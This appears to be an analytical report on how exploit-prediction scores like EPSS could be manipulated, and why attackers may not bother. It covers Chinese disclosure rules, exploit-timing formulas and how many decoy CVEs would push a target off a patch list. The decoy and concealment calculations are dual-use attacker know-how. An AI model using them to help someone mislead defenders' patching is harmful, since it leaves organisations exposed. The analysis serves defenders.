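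It is unclear whether the ministry was enforcing the new rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no public official explanation. The Chinese government sent the board a statement about Log4j but didn't answer its question about a sanction. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract. The text of the rules fits that account, because the two-day deadline applies to a supplier's own products and Alibaba didn't supply Log4j.

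Robert Silvers, who chaired the board, told reporters that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before public disclosure, CyberScoop reported. Alibaba and Apache kept the flaw quiet for about two weeks while Apache worked on a fix, which is normal practice. The penalty may still have changed other companies' behaviour, since they could see that telling the foreign maintainer first carried a risk.

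### Whether the rules reduced public disclosure

Scott and colleagues counted how often software makers credited Chinese organisations for reporting flaws. They found no clear effect of the rules at Apple or VMware. At Microsoft, monthly credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, the month a draft of the reporting duty became public. Over the following months, these credits averaged about 11, compared with the 27 the team's statistical model predicted.

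Most of that fall came from one company, the security firm Qihoo 360, which received 691 of Microsoft's 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. The US government had put it on a trade restriction list on 5 June 2020. Reports credited to individuals, to companies of unknown nationality or to nobody rose by a similar amount, so Microsoft may have kept publishing flaws reported by Qihoo without naming it. Credits can therefore fall even if researchers keep disclosing flaws.

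Cary and Del Rosso have stronger evidence for an effect, from a different Chinese database, CNVD, which the country's computer emergency response centre runs. In its section on industrial control systems, CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. The ministry must pass its reports on to CNVD, which could publish them once a patch appeared. Because so few flaws appeared, Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry isn't telling the vendors. At least one foreign company told them that reports from China had dropped sharply. But researchers may also have stopped reporting to CNVD, which is voluntary, after a compulsory system for suppliers took over.

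Edwards looked at entries in the two databases that have no CVE number, which are the ones outsiders would miss most. CNVD began adding them more slowly after the rules took effect. CNNVD had slowed almost a year earlier, so the rules can't easily explain its change. It sped up again in 2025. Edwards suggests a mix of causes, including secrecy, changes in how carefully staff match entries to CVEs, and flaws in products that few people use outside China.

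The evidence from attacks is even harder to interpret. Cary and Del Rosso cite Microsoft's judgement in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. By contrast, Recorded Future (2025) reports that China's observed use of zero-days has declined since 2023, and treats its growing capacity to find and manage flaws as a sign of stockpiling. The number of observed attacks can't show whether the rules have had an effect if a rise is taken as evidence of one and a fall as evidence of stockpiling.

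The rules probably reduced publication in CNVD, but there is little sign that they reduced the number of flaws Western vendors hear about. None of these studies counted exploit code. Comparing how many PoCs Chinese researchers posted before and after September 2021 would test the effect on predictors more directly.

### Who can take a signal down

Platforms regularly remove posts and repositories, but most of these are fake, such as those of the High Sierra and North Korean networks, and removing them helps predictors.

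Platforms sometimes remove real exploits too. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down a researcher's PoC for Microsoft Exchange flaws that attackers were already exploiting widely. GitHub said the code concerned a recently disclosed flaw under active attack. Other researchers objected, and that June GitHub changed its policy to allow exploit code for research, while keeping the right to restrict it if attackers use GitHub to deliver exploits in an ongoing campaign. Such a removal would take exploit code out of public view during the attacks that a predictor is meant to anticipate.

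An ordinary outsider therefore can't remove signals, because they have no power over other people's posts, but a government can if it controls a database or can fine the people who publish. Platform owners and authors can also remove signals, though usually for reasons unrelated to helping an attacker.

Removing a public exploit matters more if the predictor uses only current data. Log4Shell's score fell when its Metasploit module was removed and recovered when the module returned, so EPSS version 2 apparently used only what was public on the day. A model could instead keep counting a reviewed exploit after it is deleted, since attackers who copied the code still have it. But a fake that passed review would then also count forever. A sensible compromise would be to keep the signal when a genuine exploit disappears and drop it only when a reviewer finds that the code never worked.

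### Telling concealment from missing observations

A flaw or an attack is concealed only if someone knew about it and chose to keep it out of the record. Often nobody knew, or the people who did were slow. Edwards cites CVE-2022-4886, a flaw in the web software ingress-nginx. The Chinese database CNNVD dates its entry to April 2022, but the CVE List published the flaw in October 2023. If CNNVD's date is right, EPSS could not have scored the flaw for 18 months, and the delay may have been unintentional.

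The most useful evidence shows who had the information before it became public, and when. It can come from dated emails to a vendor, submission logs and leaked documents. The reports about Alibaba include such details, so the two weeks before Log4Shell's disclosure are easier to interpret than the 57 days before CNNVD's entry for CVE-2017-0199.

Comparison groups can help when such documents are missing. Among the CVEs that NVD published within six days, researchers could match those that Chinese groups later exploited with similar ones that other groups exploited. If CNNVD had been slower to publish only the CVEs that Chinese groups exploited, it would be hard to attribute the delay to workload. The researchers would need copies of CNNVD made at the time, because its current dates can't be trusted.

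Companies that store network traffic can search it again for attacks once a flaw is public. Their sensors missed any attacks found this way because they had no rule to recognise them. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because an attacker who used an exploit on five organisations may never have touched a sensor, and only those organisations' own records could show the attack.

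## When hiding an exploit or promoting a decoy pays

An attacker gains from manipulating a predictor only if it keeps victims unpatched for longer and the extra time is worth the effort. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for valuing that time. Axelrod and Iliev had governments with secret exploits in mind, but the formula also fits someone with a private exploit for a published CVE.

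### What a longer unpatched period is worth

Using an exploit risks losing it, because victims may notice the attack and fix the flaw. Waiting is also risky, since they may fix the flaw anyway. Axelrod and Iliev express these risks as two probabilities:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the exploit will still work in the next period (a year, say) if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work then if the attacker holds it back.

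The attacker knows what is at stake today, *s*, but knows only how often high and low stakes come up in general. The best policy is to choose a threshold *T* and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. If *G(T)* is the average gain on those occasions and *w* is the discount on gains a year later, the exploit's value *V* is

$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,\big(G(T)+wSV\big)+\big(1-\Pr(s\ge T)\big)\,wPV$$

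The first term covers the years in which the attacker uses the exploit, and the second the years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{(1-wP)+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w\,(P-S)}$$

In the paper's own example the stakes each year are a roll of a die, *w* is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving, so *S* = *P*/2. The values for a short-lived and a long-lived exploit are:

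| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value if *P* = 0.1 | Value if *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | **3.66** | 5.88 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 2.68 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

For example, the best value on the right comes from using the exploit on a 3 or higher, which happens four years in six with an average gain of 4.5:

$$V=\frac{\tfrac46\times 4.5}{(1-0.81)+\tfrac46\times 0.9\times 0.45}=\frac{3.0}{0.46}\approx 6.52$$

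The left-hand column is close to what an attacker would face at an ordinary company. The median company fixes 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities a month, so if every flaw had the same chance of a fix, about 13% would still be open after a year. The right-hand column fits a flaw that the company has decided not to fix, perhaps because of a low score. The attacker should use the short-lived exploit at once, whatever the stakes, but should hold the long-lived one when the stakes are only 1 or 2.

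The longer unpatched period raises the exploit's value by 2.86, a little less than the 3.5 that an average use brings in. A rational attacker would pay at most 2.86 to keep the flaw off the defenders' list.

This is a generous estimate, because it raises stealth (*S*) from 0.05 to 0.45 along with persistence (*P*). Once someone notices an attack, a low EPSS score no longer protects the exploit, because CISA may add the CVE to its KEV list, and many teams then patch it regardless of its score. If *S* stays at 0.05 and only *P* rises to 0.9, the best policy is to wait for a 4, the exploit is worth 4.37, and the gain from hiding it shrinks to 0.70. Manipulating a predictor is therefore worth much more to an attacker whose attacks go unnoticed.

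Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face roughly the same stakes every day, so they should use an exploit right away and keep using it for as long as they can. For them Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is 1, so persistence cancels out of the formula and the value is *G*/(1 − *wS*). Because they never wait, they gain nothing from extra time before the first use.

A commentary on the University of Kent's blog objected that the model requires users to guess probabilities and to measure things nobody can measure, such as the size of an attack's effect. The objection is fair, and the paper's four case studies barely test the model, because Axelrod and Iliev fitted it to events that had already happened. The direction of the results is still useful. Patient attackers are hard for a predictor to handle, because the CVE is labeled "not exploited" for as long as they wait.

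An attacker with an exploit for an undisclosed flaw has no reason to manipulate public signals, because a flaw without a published CVE has no score to lower.

### Decoys and the defender's rule

Decoys can hide a target without changing its score, but only under some patching rules. Suppose a team patches the 100 highest-scoring CVEs on its systems each month, and the attacker's target ranks 90th. Eleven decoys placed above it push it down to 101st. In general, a target at rank *r* on a list of *N* needs

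$$d=N-r+1$$

decoys, so a target ranked 5th would need 96.

Now suppose the team instead patches every CVE above a threshold. One hundred of its CVEs qualify, the target is again 90th, and the team can make 120 fixes a month. Eleven decoys raise the number of fixes to 111, so the team can still patch the target and every other CVE that qualifies.

| Defender's rule | Effect of 11 decoys above the target | Fewest decoys that could leave it unpatched this month |
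|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by score | Target falls to 101st and off the list | 11 |
| Everything above a threshold, highest scores first | 11 extra fixes, target patched | 31 |
| Everything above a threshold, in random order | 11 extra fixes, target patched | 21, for a 1 in 121 chance |
| KEV list first, with the target on it | None on the target | No number is enough |

In random order, the attacker would need 140 decoys to have an even chance of the team missing the target.

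Decoys also stop working once defenders patch them. A team that patches the top 100 CVEs each month will patch the 89 genuine CVEs above the target and the 11 decoys, so the target will be first in the queue the next month. To keep it off the list again, the attacker needs 100 new entries above it. If 60 genuine ones arrive each month, the attacker has to plant 40 new decoys each month.

The decoys also have to be in software that the victim runs. A team with 5,000 open CVEs (an assumed figure) has about 1.6% of the 318,000 that EPSS covers, so an attacker who picked decoys at random would need about 700 to land eleven on that team's list. Choosing CVEs in popular products would reduce that number, but it can backfire. Microsoft's Windows updates are cumulative, so a team that rushes out a Windows update because of a decoy also installs all earlier Windows fixes, possibly including the one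 for the target.

Counts in Heaton (2026), *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"*, provide a rough estimate of how far the decoys' scores would have to rise. Of 400,837 public vulnerabilities, 17,217 had an EPSS score of 10% or more and 4,306 had 50% or more. If scores were distributed the same way among the 5,000 open CVEs in the example, about 215 would score at least 10% and about 54 at least 50%, so the CVE ranked 90th would score between 10% and 50%. To reach that rank, a neglected CVE at 0.1% would need to rise by at least 4.7 in *z*, the sum of the outputs of EPSS's trees. That is about 14 times the shift in Ikar's live test, if the test caused the shift at all.

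CVEs ranked just below the target need a much smaller score increase to overtake it. If the target were 90th on a list of the top 100 and the eleven CVEs below it all overtook it, only the target would drop off the list, and hardly anyone would notice. But a fake repository would probably not raise scores that are already so high.

Most published advice is to prioritise patches by threshold. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends patching the KEV list first, then everything above a chosen EPSS score. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* recommends patching KEV entries within hours, CVEs with an EPSS score of 0.088 or more within 24 hours, and then those with a severity score of 7.0 or more.

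A threshold can unintentionally become a top-100 rule. *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, by Michael Roytman of Empirical Security, suggests setting the threshold by the team's capacity or its tolerance for risk. A team that raises its threshold whenever the list outgrows its capacity is patching only the top *N*, so decoys again push the attacker's targets off the list. If it instead sets the threshold by risk tolerance and lets the list grow, it builds up a backlog, but the backlog is visible.

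Defenders can also use knowledge of their own systems to limit the effect of decoys. Joye Purser of the data-security company Cohesity, interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *What vulnerability prioritization looks like when KEV, EPSS, and CVSS disagree*, ranks known exploitation first, then EPSS, then severity. Purser then adjusts for how exposed and how important the affected system is. This adjustment would move a decoy on an isolated machine down the list, however high its score. An attacker outside the company seldom knows which machines are isolated.

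### Why an attacker may not bother

Nobody seems to have documented a real attempt to move a predictor's score for gain. The closest recorded cases are Ikar's test, which was a demonstration, and the fake exploits and altered database dates, which appear to have had other purposes. The lack of documented attempts doesn't show that none have happened, since a small successful manipulation would look like the ordinary daily movement of scores. Still, there are good reasons to think few attackers have tried.

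Patching is slow even when attackers do nothing to delay it. Purser thinks 24 to 72 hours is a reasonable target for a critical, internet-facing flaw under attack, but expects many mid-sized organisations to struggle to meet it consistently. Other flaws wait much longer. At the median company's pace, about 60% of open flaws would still be open after three months.

Predictors also miss exploits when nobody has manipulated the public signals. CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in Juniper's network equipment, is on the KEV list, yet 蔡小靚 (2026) found in *Day 9｜EPSS* that its EPSS score was only 1.7%. The flaw requires local access and has appeared only in a few targeted attacks, so widespread sensors rarely detect it. An attacker with an exploit like that already has a low score without hiding anything, as do many others whose CVEs leave little public trace.

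Some attacks begin too early for any score to matter. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, much as in 2024 and 2025. For 23.4% of the CVEs newly known to be exploited, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks by the time the CVE was published. In those cases, a false signal planted after publication can't help or hurt defenders because the attacks have already begun.

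Exploiting a flaw quickly is also getting easier. Anthropic warns that AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to an exploit, so the time between the two is shrinking. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploit CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Attackers in that position would do better to spend a week attacking than planting decoys.

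Manipulation can also attract the attention it is meant to avoid. Decoys lead analysts to the accounts and repositories behind them, and an analyst who finds many fakes in one month will wonder what they were meant to hide. The accounts may cost only a few thousand dollars, but a government that has kept an exploit secret for a year risks losing something worth much more. It can instead use the exploit quietly against a few victims, without paying for decoys.

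The attacker most likely to benefit is therefore someone who has a private exploit for a published CVE that already scores high enough for teams to patch it, can attack without being noticed, and wants to wait. Few published flaws meet these conditions for long, because a high score usually comes from public exploit code, which other attackers can also use.

### Other people with a reason to move a score

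Software vendors often write the CVE records for their own products, so they could try to keep a flaw's score low by describing it vaguely. A low score spares them bad headlines and spares their customers an emergency. But many vendors want customers to install updates quickly, and a high score helps with that. Intent would also be very hard to prove, because a vague description may come from a cautious lawyer or from someone trying not to help attackers.

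Sellers of exploits gain from anything that keeps an exploit working longer. Axelrod and Iliev cite reports from 2012 and 2013 that the most valuable secret exploits could fetch over $100,000, in a market where most buyers and sellers avoid publicity. In their die example, raising persistence from 0.1 to 0.9 made an exploit worth 78% more to its owner, so a buyer should be willing to pay correspondingly more. As with other attackers, though, the easiest way for sellers to protect an exploit is to keep it secret.

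People seeking a reputation want scores to rise, or at least want attention, and they are the only group for which there is plenty of evidence. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers. It attributes part of the 16.5% annual rise in flaws covered by exploits to AI-written PoCs, many of them broken or fake. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's roughly 48,000 CVEs. About a fifth of the 48,000 had some kind of public exploit, and attackers had exploited at most about one in twenty of those.

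Researchers who find flaws also have an interest in making their discoveries look dangerous, because this brings bounties and speaking invitations. A rival might want those discoveries to look harmless, or might plant a few fakes to embarrass a competing predictor and publicise its errors. Ikar's test won press coverage with one empty repository, so publicity is a real incentive. No known case has gone beyond a demonstration.

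The maintainers of EPSS also have commercial interests. Empirical Security sells models trained on a customer's own systems, and its *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* argues that EPSS is only a first step because it can't account for what each organisation runs. The company admits that it may be biased, but the argument is correct and also describes a defence against decoys reasonably well. Empirical Security would not gain from moving individual scores, because its business depends on people trusting them.

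### More users for the same score

A successful manipulation would reach far more people now than when researchers first simulated one in 2015. In February 2025, GitHub announced in *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* that EPSS scores were generally available in Dependabot, its service that warns software projects about flaws in the code they depend on. Developers can sort and filter their alerts by score. Empirical Security's list of more than 100 vendors that use its models also includes Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable.

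Anthropic's guide added a prominent recommendation in April 2026, which Empirical Security cited when it announced version 5 of the model. Security teams had particular reason to read the guide because it came out in the same week as Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws.

Because many teams use the same model, one altered score misleads them in the same way on the same day. If each team used a different model, an attacker would have to fool each model separately. The effect of a decoy attack still depends on each team's list. Eleven decoys might displace the target at one company, add eleven fixes at another and be irrelevant at a third that doesn't run the software. Misleading thousands of users is more useful to an attacker who picks victims at random than to one with a single victim in mind, who gains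 little from the rest.

Wide use of exploit predictors also changes how companies act on the scores. Anthropic recommends automating patches wherever an occasional outage is acceptable. Without a person reading each entry, a team would not notice that a decoy's exploit file was empty. But an automated team can make many more fixes, so a decoy is less likely to displace another fix. Decoys are only a nuisance to a company that can patch everything above its threshold overnight. They are most dangerous where software ranks the queue and people still do the patching.

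### Decoys in the 2026 surge of disclosures

The number of CVEs more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, by Google's count.

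Exploitation has grown much more slowly. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of the CVEs published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The counts differ because each organisation uses its own sources and inclusion criteria.

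The surge in new CVEs most affects teams that rank flaws by severity. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new CVEs rated high or critical in the second quarter, up from 4,268 a year earlier, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40. If the extra CVEs are spread evenly, a target flaw that used to rank 90th by severity now ranks about 180th, so it drops off a top-100 list even if attackers promote no decoys.

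The effect should be smaller for teams that rank by EPSS. Each score is the probability that attackers will try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days, so if the scores are accurate, their sum is the expected number of CVEs that attackers will try to exploit in that period. If that number grows more slowly than the catalogue, most new CVEs must have very low scores, and a decoy would still have to outrank about as many high-scoring CVEs as before.

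But the surge makes decoys harder to spot. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that Microsoft's monthly update of 10 November fixed 1,093 flaws and that the company knew of attacks on only one of them. The October update fixed 1,408, more than Microsoft published in all of 2025. Another eleven alarming-looking entries would be hard to notice in a list that long. If the same number of analysts has to check twice as many CVEs, they can spend only half as long on each, and they may miss a fake they would once have caught.

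As the number of CVEs grows, published flaws also stay open longer. Suppose a company's backlog doubles but it still makes the same number of fixes each month, so the share it fixes monthly falls from 15.5% to about 7.8%. The chance that a given flaw is still open after six months rises from 36% to 62%. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, persistence has increased without any effort from the attacker, which makes an exploit for a published CVE more valuable and manipulation less necessary. Automated patching could cancel this effect, at least for companies that can afford it.

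Keeping a flaw secret is becoming less worthwhile. Axelrod and Iliev argued that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the more likely someone else is to find the one an attacker is saving. The flaw is then less likely to stay usable and its price falls, so the attacker should strike sooner and for lower stakes. Their evidence in 2014 was that people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two major browsers over three years. AI has probably made that estimate too low. By mid-2026, VulnCheck could link only 126 published CVEs to the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing, and by 9 November the total was 442. The remaining findings presumably include duplicates and minor bugs, but any genuine flaw among them could be one that an attacker is saving, and releasing a fix would end its secrecy.
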